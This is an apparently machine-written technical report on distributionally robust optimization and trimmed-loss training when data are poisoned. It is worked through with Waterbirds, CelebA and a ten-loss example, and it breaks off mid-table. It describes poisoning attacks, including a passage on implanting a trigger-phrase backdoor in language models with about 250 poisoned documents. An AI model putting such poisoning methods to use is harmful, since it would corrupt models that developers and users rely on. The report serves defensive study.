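# Distributionally robust optimization and outlier robustness when training data are poisoned

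## Training data, poisoning and distribution shift

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a family of methods for training statistical models that must work on data unlike their training data. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over the training examples. DRO minimizes the expected error under the worst distribution in some set around the training distribution, which in its common forms amounts to giving more weight to the examples that the model currently fits worst. Outlier-robust training comes from robust statistics and addresses the problem that some training examples may be wrong, either through clerical error or because someone planted them. It usually gives the worst-fitting examples less weight, or none. A dataset can easily have both problems, and then the two methods conflict.

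### Loss and ordinary training

Suppose a model has to sort photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make its outputs agree with the labels on a set of example photographs. A loss function $\ell(\theta; z)$ measures the disagreement on one example $z$, which consists of an input $x$ and its label $y$. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to $y$. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, 50% gives about 0.69, and 2% gives about 3.9. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

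Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the formal name for ordinary training. In the notation of Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; z_i),$$

so each of the $n$ examples has weight $1/n$, whoever supplied it and however common its kind. Equal weight doesn't quite mean equal influence. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the push that one example exerts on the model's log-odds equals one minus the probability of its label, which is about 0.1 for an example with loss 0.1 and 0.98 for an example with loss 4. Badly fitted examples therefore already push hardest under ERM, before any method reweights them.

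ERM is justified by the assumption that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the model will be used. Under that assumption, their average loss estimates the expected loss in use, and the estimate improves as $n$ grows. The assumption can fail because of a problem in the training data, such as poisoning, or because the distribution in use differs from the training distribution.

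### Clean data, training data and data in use

It helps to distinguish three distributions. The clean distribution $P$ produces uncorrupted examples, the contaminated distribution $P_{\text{train}}$ produces the examples the training algorithm receives, and the test distribution $P_{\text{test}}$ produces the examples the trained model encounters in use. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) arranges them in a chain: contamination turns $P$ into $P_{\text{train}}$, sampling turns $P_{\text{train}}$ into a finite dataset, and a shift between training and use leads to $P_{\text{test}}$.

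For a classifier of skin lesion photographs, $P$ might be the distribution of photographs with correct diagnoses. $P_{\text{train}}$ would be the same photographs after a clerk had swapped some of the diagnoses, and $P_{\text{test}}$ might come from another hospital with many more elderly patients. Either $P_{\text{train}}$ or $P_{\text{test}}$ can differ from $P$ without the other doing so. Even if all three distributions coincide, a small sample can still mislead by chance, which is the ordinary problem of overfitting. The developer has only a sample from $P_{\text{train}}$, so any belief about $P$ or $P_{\text{test}}$ has to come from outside the data.

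### Two models of contamination

The oldest formal account of bad training data comes from the statistician Peter Huber. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, a paper on combining the two kinds of robustness, write Huber's model as

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon\tilde{P}, \qquad 0<\varepsilon<\tfrac12 .$$

Here $\tilde{P}$ is an arbitrary outlier distribution and $\varepsilon$ is the contamination level. Each example is drawn from $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from $\tilde{P}$ with probability $\varepsilon$, so with 10,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, about 100 will be outliers. These can be anything from typing errors to images that an attacker carefully designed. The contamination level is limited to one half because beyond that the outliers could outnumber the clean data and be mistaken for it.

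Huber's adversary can only add examples and must choose them without seeing the clean ones, as the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes. The strong contamination model, which Li and colleagues adopt, drops both limits. Its adversary inspects all $N$ clean examples and replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them with arbitrary points. Kamath (2024) stresses in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that replacing examples includes removing them. This matters a great deal for rare groups. If a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 100 from some small group, a Huber adversary can dilute the group, but a strong adversary with $\varepsilon = 1\%$ can delete it.

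Either adversary can move the mean arbitrarily far, and Kamath illustrates this with an adversary who moves a single data point very far away. Ten measurements, nine equal to 1 and one equal to 1,001, have a mean of 101 and a median of 1. For normally distributed data with known variance, the median of a contaminated sample stays within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n} + \varepsilon$ of the true center, so contamination adds an error at most proportional to its level, $\varepsilon$.

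Despite that bound, a tiny $\varepsilon$ isn't safe for neural networks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. This doesn't contradict the result about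 the median, which bounds the error in one overall quantity. A backdoor changes behavior on inputs that clean text almost never contains, so it can leave the overall quantity nearly unchanged.

### Kinds of poison

Poison is an outlier that an attacker has planted or altered to change the trained model. Attackers do this in several ways, and the differences matter later in this report because only some kinds of poison have wrong labels.

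In a dirty-label backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that carry both a trigger pattern and a wrong label, so that the model learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, so an ordinary check on held-out data would not have revealed the attack.

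In a subpopulation attack, the attacker degrades the model's accuracy on one chosen kind of input without affecting the rest, typically by adding examples of that kind with flipped labels. The attack needs no trigger at test time. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) added 126 points to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and produced a 74% error rate on one subpopulation while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same.

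In a clean-label targeted attack, the attacker slightly changes correctly labelled training images to make the model misclassify one particular input. Checking the labels does not reveal the attack, because they are all still correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) found in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that one such image could suffice when the developer reuses an already trained network, and that about 50 made the attack reliable when the developer trains the whole network. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) extended the attack to ImageNet, a far larger image collection, by changing pixel values by less than 8 in 0.1% of the images. They adjusted these images so that training on them would update the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label. In their example, an attacker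 wants one suitcase to pass a luggage scanner.

The usual score for an attack is its attack success rate, the share of cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. What counts as a case depends on the attack, so success rates for different attacks are not on the same scale. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), a study of poisoning in datasets with rare groups, uses a different measure for each of three attacks. For a backdoor, it counts the test images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it. For a clean-label targeted attack, it counts the targets that the model misclassifies. For a subpopulation attack, it uses the relative drop in accuracy on the chosen group compared with a model trained without poison, which can be negative if a defense helps that group.

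### Groups whose shares change

The data a model meets in use often differ from its training data in their mix of groups. The population can be written as a mixture $P = \sum_g \pi_g P_g$, where $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within it. *ProME* (2026) defines subpopulation shift as a change in the shares $\pi_g$ between training and use, while each $P_g$ can stay the same. In the skin-lesion example, elderly patients' lesions look the same in both hospitals but make up a larger share of cases in the second. Other shifts introduce kinds of data that training never covered. According to *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), the WILDS benchmark classifies these separately as domain shift.

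A minority group is a legitimate group with a small share of the training data. Average accuracy can hide a model's errors on such a group. If the group makes up 1% of the data and the model gets every member wrong, average accuracy drops by only one percentage point. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Average accuracy cannot fall below this value when the groups' shares change, as long as the groups themselves stay the same. However, in *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other important measures.

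### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most experiments on rare groups use the same two image collections. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so a model may learn to rely on the background. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

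CelebA has 162,770 training portraits of celebrities, and the task is to classify their hair as blond or not blond. Most of the blond people are women. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the training portraits, or about 0.9%.

With ERM, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but only 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The Waterbirds average stays high because misclassifying 40% of a group that makes up 1.2% of the data lowers it by less than half a percentage point. The same models correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in even the worst group, so the failure appeared only on new images.

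Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then added poison to both sets. In their backdoor experiments the attacker takes images from a common group, stamps a white square near the corner and gives them the label of the rare group's class. The training data then have this composition:

| Waterbirds | Share | CelebA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 72.0% | Woman, not blond | 44.0% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | Man, not blond | 40.1% |
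| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | Blond woman | 14.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | Blond man | 0.9% |
| Poison: landbird on land, labeled "waterbird" | 1.0% | Poison: man, not blond, labeled "blond" | 1.0% |

Sorting these images by label and background puts the poisoned landbirds and the genuine waterbirds on land in the same group, in almost equal numbers. In CelebA, the poisoned images outnumber the genuine blond men in their group. An adversary under the strong contamination model could do more damage, since a budget of 1.2% is enough to replace all 56 waterbirds on land.

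### Ten losses

A small invented batch is enough to show the difficulty in numbers. It has ten training examples with the following losses partway through training:

| Examples | Losses |
|---|---|
| Seven easy, correctly labeled examples | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Two correctly labeled examples from a minority group | 1.5, 1.8 |
| One mislabeled example | 4.0 |

The losses add up to 8.9, so the ERM loss is 0.89. The mislabeled example makes up 10% of the batch, which is the contamination level in Huber's model, and contributes 45% of the total loss.

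The losses for the minority examples are about what one finds in practice. For a CelebA model trained without poison, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues report average losses of 0.07 on non-blond men, 0.16 on non-blond women, 0.79 on blond women and 1.90 on blond men. The losses also depend on the stage of training, since a large network trained to the end would fit all ten labels, including the wrong one, and every loss would be near zero.

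Converting the high losses back into probabilities shows that they have different causes. The model gives the correct label a probability of 22% on one minority example and 17% on the other, so it is wrong on both and can learn from them. On the mislabeled example, it gives the recorded label 2%, and since there are only two classes, it gives the true label 98%. The model is right on this example, and correcting the label would reduce the loss to 0.02.

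The training algorithm, however, receives only the inputs, the labels and the ten losses, with nothing to mark an example as "minority" or "mislabeled". DRO in its common forms would give more weight to the examples with the highest losses, while trimming would leave them out. Choosing between the two methods requires first deciding which of the three high-loss examples the model should learn from.

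## Worst-case objectives and the weight they give hard examples

A developer who trains with DRO does not go through the high-loss examples one by one. The developer chooses in advance a set of distributions on which the model should do well, and the weight of each example follows from that choice. Sagawa and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\ell(\theta;z)].$$

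Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the ambiguity set, which many papers call the uncertainty set. The inner sup (supremum) is in effect the model's largest expected loss over the distributions in $\mathcal{Q}$, and the outer minimization picks the model for which this loss is smallest. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the problem reduces to ERM. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is very large, training prepares the model for distributions that will never occur and makes it worse on those that will.

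### From a ball of distributions to weights on examples

One common ambiguity set is a ball that contains every distribution close enough to the training distribution $P$. To measure closeness, take a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and define the $f$-divergence

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right].$$

The ratio $dQ/dP$ is how many times as common an example is under $Q$ as under $P$. If the two distributions are equal, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The ball of radius $\rho$ contains every $Q$ with $D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho$.

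Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, show how this ball turns into weights on examples. Write $r(z)$ for the ratio. The expected loss under $Q$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\int q(z)\,\ell(z)\,dz=\int p(z)\,\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,\ell(z)\,dz=\mathbb{E}_P[r\,\ell].$$

Since $Q$ is a probability distribution, $r$ cannot be negative and must average 1 under $P$. Membership in the ball means $\mathbb{E}_P[f(r)]\le\rho$. With $n$ training examples in place of $P$, the worst case becomes

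$$\max_{r}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i\ge 0,\quad \frac1n\sum_i r_i=1,\quad \frac1n\sum_i f(r_i)\le\rho .$$

In the worst-case objective, example $i$ has weight $r_i/n$ instead of the $1/n$ it has in ERM. Moving weight from a low-loss example to a high-loss one always raises the weighted sum of losses, so the maximizing weights favor high-loss examples as much as the radius permits. The inputs and labels affect the weights only through the loss.

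These weights can only make existing training examples more or less common. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, mention Wasserstein balls as an alternative that also allows examples absent from the training data, though the resulting problems are harder to solve. With a divergence ball, training can alternate between computing the worst-case weights for the current model and taking a gradient step on the weighted loss.

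### The worst fraction of the data

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. Its ambiguity set caps the ratio $r_i$ at $1/\alpha$, so no example has a weight above $1/(\alpha n)$. The worst-case distribution assigns this maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses and zero weight to the rest.

A short calculation turns this maximum over $n$ weights into a minimum over one number. Pick any threshold $\eta$ and write $(x)_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. For any weights within the cap,

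$$\mathbb{E}[r\ell]=\eta+\mathbb{E}[r(\ell-\eta)]\ \le\ \eta+\mathbb{E}[r(\ell-\eta)_+]\ \le\ \eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[(\ell-\eta)_+].$$

The equality holds because the weights average 1. The next step drops the negative terms, and the last one uses the cap. Both inequalities become equalities if $\eta$ cuts off exactly the top fraction $\alpha$ of losses and each loss above it has ratio $1/\alpha$. This gives the dual form

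$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where inf, the infimum, is in effect the smallest value. Training can minimize over $\eta$ and $\theta$ together. For large datasets, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gave algorithms for convex losses whose number of gradient evaluations does not grow with the dataset. Their methods were 9 to 36 times more efficient than processing the full dataset at every step.

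In the batch of ten losses, the cap on each example's weight at $\alpha=0.3$ is 1/3, so the objective is the average of the two minority losses, 1.5 and 1.8, and the mislabeled example's loss of 4.0. This average is 2.43, compared with 0.89 for ERM. The dual form gives the same value: with $\eta=1.5$, the nonzero excess losses are 0.3 and 2.5, which average 0.28 over the ten examples, and $1.5+0.28/0.3=2.43$.

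The mislabeled example and the two minority examples each go from a weight of 1/10 to 1/3, and the seven easy examples get zero weight. The mislabeled example's share of the total push on the log-odds rises from about 25% to 38%.

### Squaring the excess

$\chi^2$-DRO uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$. Large ratios use up the radius quickly, but no cap applies to any single weight. Zhai and colleagues give its dual form as

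$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta)_+^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}\Big\}.$$

The worst-case weights are proportional to $(\ell-\eta)_+$, so an example's weight keeps growing with its loss. CVaR instead gives equal weight to losses of 1.5 and 4.0 once both are in the worst fraction.

Zhai and colleagues show that, for a small radius $\rho$, the objective equals the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$, so it is ERM with a penalty on uneven losses. In the ten-loss batch, a radius of 0.1 gives an objective of 1.42 and puts 22% of the weight on the mislabeled example.

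To protect a group with share $\alpha$, Zhai and colleagues use a much larger radius, $\rho=\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)^2$. With that radius the batch looks like this:

| Objective | Seven easy examples together | Minority, loss 1.5 | Minority, loss 1.8 | Mislabeled, loss 4.0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.89 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.3$ | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.43 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.90 |
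| $\chi^2$-DRO, $\alpha=0.3$ | 0 | 6% | 15% | 79% | 3.51 |
| $\chi^2$-DRO, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 4.00 |

The minority group's actual share is 0.2. A developer who knows this and sets $\alpha=0.2$ gets a worse result than with $\alpha=0.3$, because the mislabeled example takes the place of a genuine minority example. Under $\chi^2$-DRO, the mislabeled example takes all the weight. The last row is partly due to the small batch, since the radius at $\alpha=0.2$ is 8, and a radius of 4.5 is enough to put all the weight on one of ten examples. With $n$ examples, the required radius is $(n-1)/2$.

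Duchi and Namkoong work out what happens to an estimate of the mean as $\alpha$ shrinks further. Suppose the data come from several populations, each scattered around its own center, and the loss is the squared distance. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the CVaR estimate moves to the center of the smallest ball that contains all the population centers, whatever the populations' sizes. If 99% of the data lie around 0 and 1% around 10, ERM gives 0.1 and the CVaR estimate approaches 5, whether the 1% is genuine or poisoned.

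### A guarantee for groups nobody has labeled

A strong argument for CVaR and $\chi^2$-DRO, despite this sensitivity, is that they protect every sufficiently large group even if nobody knows which examples belong to it.

CVaR at level $\alpha$ is at least as large as the average loss of any group that makes up a share $\pi_g\ge\alpha$ of the training data. CVaR is the maximum weighted loss over all weights that sum to one and don't exceed $1/(\alpha n)$. Giving each member of the group weight $1/(\pi_g n)$ and every other example zero satisfies these constraints, and the weighted loss is then the group's average loss. If $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group, CVaR is therefore at least as large as every group's average loss.

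$\chi^2$-DRO is larger still, because its ball contains every weighting that CVaR permits. If the ratios average 1 and none exceeds $1/\alpha$, then $\mathbb{E}[r^2]\le 1/\alpha$, and the divergence $\tfrac12(\mathbb{E}[r^2]-1)$ is at most $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)$. For $\alpha\le\tfrac12$, which always holds for the smallest of two or more separate groups, this is no more than the radius of Zhai and colleagues. Hence, as they stated in 2021,

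$$\max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell]\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\ \le\ \chi^2\text{-DRO}\quad\text{with}\quad \rho=\tfrac12\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)^2 .$$

The same arithmetic shows that a radius of $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)$ would be enough. For a group with a 1% share, that radius is 49.5, compared with about 4,900 from the usual formula. In the ten-loss batch at $\alpha=0.2$, the smaller radius cuts the mislabeled example's weight from 100% to 66%, so part of the weight that $\chi^2$-DRO puts on outliers comes from using a larger radius than necessary.

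Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, had used a $\chi^2$ ball for this purpose because many services never record their users' demographics. They worried about a feedback loop in which users whom a model serves badly leave, so the next training set contains fewer people like them and the next model serves them worse. In a simulation with two groups initially equal in size, the minority's accuracy under ERM collapsed on most runs after about 300 rounds of retraining, while $\chi^2$-DRO kept it at about 80%.

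They also trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English, and paid people to retype tweets with the systems and rate their satisfaction. They used these ratings to simulate how the user population would change. DRO raised median satisfaction among the minority users from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share willing to continue using the system from 0.7 to 0.85.

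The guarantee is more useful the closer the bound is to the group's actual loss. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the bound is tight if everyone within a group has the same loss, and loose if a group that does well on average has a tail of very high losses. Outliers create such a tail. Under Huber's contamination model the bound still holds, because a clean group makes up a share $(1-\varepsilon)\pi_g$ of the training data and a slightly smaller $\alpha$ covers it, but outliers can push the bound further above the group's actual loss. In the batch at $\alpha=0.2$, the minority group's average loss is 1.65, while CVaR is 2.90 and $\chi^2$-DRO is 4.00. A training step can lower either bound by fitting the wrong label, without lowering the minority group's loss.

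### When the worst case returns the ordinary classifier

Hu and colleagues doubted that divergence balls help classifiers even on clean data. A classifier's users care about its error rate, which is the average of the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). Every mistake has the same loss, so the worst-case weights are larger than the ordinary weights by the same factor for all mistakes, and the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error rate. Hu and colleagues proved that for any $f$-divergence ball, the worst-case error and the ordinary error rate rank classifiers in the same order as long as the worst-case error is below 100%.

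For the 0-1 loss, CVaR equals the error rate divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose classifier A misclassifies every member of a group that makes up 8% of the data and nothing else, while classifier B misclassifies 10% of every group. Their worst-group errors are 100% and 10%. At $\alpha=0.2$, CVaR is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so minimizing CVaR favors A. At $\alpha=0.08$, where the guarantee covers the small group, both have a CVaR of 1, so CVaR does not distinguish them.

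This result does not cover the smooth losses used in training, such as cross-entropy, so Hu and colleagues proved two more. First, if the model can represent any function and the data are unlimited, DRO with the usual classification losses has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the unshifted training distribution. Second, for a binary classifier with limited data and a limited model, any solution of DRO is also a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers but not necessarily more robust to shifts.

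Their experiments on eight small datasets with linear models fit this account. DRO with a ball defined by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another $f$-divergence, had higher ordinary test error than ERM on all eight, for instance 30.8% against 25.2% on a set of satellite images. Under the worst shift in class shares, it was still worse than ERM on five, equal on one and better on two. They suspected that outliers were the cause but did not remove any to check.

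Divergence-based DRO may still help in regression, where the training loss is often the same loss that matters in deployment. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a steeper loss can then make a model more robust, but also extremely sensitive to outliers. For classification, they attributed the problem to letting DRO weight every example separately, so they grouped the examples by class or subcategory and required all members of a group to share one weight. Under the class shifts, this gave lower worst-case error than both ERM and ordinary DRO on seven of the eight datasets.

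### Group DRO

Group DRO also uses shared weights, and its ambiguity set is every mixture of $m$ known groups, $\sum_g q_gP_g$, where the $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it reaches that value when the worst group has all the weight. The objective is therefore

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;z)].$$

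In the ten-loss batch, the objective depends on which group the mislabeled example is recorded in. If it is recorded in the majority group, that group's average loss is 0.70 and the minority's is 1.65, so the objective gives the mislabeled example no weight. If its wrong label puts it in the minority group, the minority's average loss becomes 2.43, and the objective has the same value and weights as CVaR at $\alpha=0.3$.

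Always training on the single worst group makes the target jump back and forth. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) instead keep a running weight $q_g$ for each group and update it along with the model. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each group, and then an example from that group.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta_q$ a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
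3. Update the model with the example's gradient times $q_g$.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured the average loss of four groups in CelebA, which ranged from 0.07 for non-blond men to 1.90 for blond men. If the groups started with equal weights, the step size were 0.1, and each group came up ten times before these losses changed, blond men would have 60% of the weight, although they are 0.9% of the data. As the model improves on them, their loss falls and their weight stops growing relative to the others.

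For convex losses, the expected gap to the best possible worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Neural network losses are not convex, but Sagawa and colleagues found that the algorithm also worked well there, with a running time within 5% of ordinary training.

A simpler alternative is to fix the group weights in advance, for example in inverse proportion to group size. In *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, Słowik and Bottou (2022) proved that every solution of group DRO is a stationary point of the average loss on some fixed mixture of the groups. Training on that mixture is equivalent to group DRO when the losses are convex, but otherwise the solution can be a local maximum of the mixture's average loss. In both cases, one must first find the mixture. In the 2019 experiments, inverse-size weights came close to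 group DRO on Waterbirds, with 88.0% worst-group accuracy against 91.4%. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward the other, they reached only 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%.

### Networks that fit everything

Large networks can fit every training example with zero loss. The average loss, the worst group's loss, and the loss under any other weighting are then all zero, so group DRO's weights cannot change which model is best by training loss. The network still does badly on new images from the rare group because it has memorized that group's few training examples without learning what they have in common.

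Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept their networks from fitting the training data perfectly. One method was a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, which punishes large parameter values. They raised its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The worst-group test accuracies were:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
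|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularization alone worsened performance on the worst group. A network that cannot fit every example must get some wrong, and under ERM, errors on the rare group add the least to the average loss. Group DRO gives those errors more weight. Stronger regularization did not help the language model BERT on MultiNLI, however, while early stopping did.

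Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group had a 15.4-point gap between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 points for the largest group. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant tuned on held-out data. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for one of 3,500. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

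In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) names two drawbacks of group DRO, which are that it needs regularization and that it needs a group label on every training example. Nguyen's method trains the network's feature layers on one part of the data and retrains the final classification layer on another, so that the final layer does not learn from examples the rest of the network has memorized.

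### Finding the groups from a first model

Two other methods avoid using group labels in the training set by first inspecting an ordinary model. The simpler one, from *Just Train Twice* (JTT, 2021), trains a model with ERM for a limited number of passes and collects the training examples it misclassifies into an error set. It then trains a new model on a dataset that contains each example from the error set $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once. Stopping the first model early is essential because a fully trained model might misclassify no training examples.

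If the losses in the ten-loss batch came from the first model, the error set would contain the three examples whose labels that model gives less than 50% probability, with losses of 1.5, 1.8 and 4.0. With $\lambda_{\text{up}}=5$, each would have a weight of 5/22, or 23%. The mislabeled example would get the same weight as a minority example, however high its loss.

*Just Train Twice* reports worst-group accuracies that show how much its method gained over CVaR. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic online comments.

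| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT does this with a crude selection of examples. On Waterbirds, its error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these birds made up only 19.1% of the set. Which examples were chosen from each group hardly mattered, since replacing each one with a random example from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.0%.

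Keeping the error set fixed mattered more. Accuracy was 77.1% when the set was recomputed every 10 passes through the data and 88.6% when it was recomputed every 50. CVaR reselects its worst examples at each step, and on Waterbirds its selection fluctuated, at times including as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land.

JTT still needs group labels on a validation set, which it uses to choose $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the length of the first training run. When these settings were chosen for average accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, which is no better than ERM. The validation set can be small, and 119 labeled images were enough on Waterbirds.

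*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that uses no group labels, even for validation. GEORGE trains a first model in the ordinary way, compresses the activations of its second-to-last layer to a few dimensions, and clusters them separately within each class. It chooses the number of clusters automatically and splits large clusters further to catch small groups. Group DRO then uses these clusters as its groups.

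The reasoning is that the final prediction depends only on these representations, so if two groups within a class had the same distribution of representations, the model would do equally well on both. A large accuracy gap therefore implies that the groups are at least partly separable. In a set of skin lesion photographs, the clusters revealed that about half of the benign images contained a brightly colored patch, which the class labels did not record and which made those images easy to classify.

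GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds. On CelebA it raised it only from 40.3% to 53.7%, while group DRO with true group labels reached 89.3%. The CelebA cluster that best matched the blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of the cluster. Clustering the representations of a large pretrained image model instead raised that share to 93% and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%. The pretrained representations did worse than the first model's own on the other datasets, and GEORGE has no automatic way to choose between them. Neither JTT nor GEORGE checks whether the examples it singles out have correct labels, so a mislabeled image can end up in JTT's error set or in one of GEORGE's clusters along with the minority.

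## Trimming high-loss examples, and what it costs minority groups

Trimming leaves high-loss examples out of training, whereas DRO gives them more weight. The assumption behind trimming is that a label is probably wrong if the model assigns it a very low probability. Trimming works well when correct examples have low losses, but correct examples from a rare group often have high losses.

### The trimmed loss

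Let $\tau$ be the share of examples to leave out. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, choose the model and the examples to keep at the same time:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{S:\ |S|=\lfloor(1-\tau)n\rfloor}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell(\theta;z_i).$$

For a fixed model, the inner minimum keeps the examples with the lowest losses. The examples it drops are the ones that CVaR at level $\tau$ averages, so the two objectives split the ERM loss between them:

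$$\text{ERM loss}=\tau\cdot\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau+(1-\tau)\cdot\text{trimmed loss}.$$

In the ten-loss batch with $\tau=0.1$, this is $0.1\times4.0+0.9\times0.54=0.89$. The batch also shows how quickly the result changes with $\tau$. The last column gives the two minority examples' share of the total push on the log-odds.

| Share left out | Examples removed | Trimmed loss | Minority share of the push |
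|---|---|---|---|
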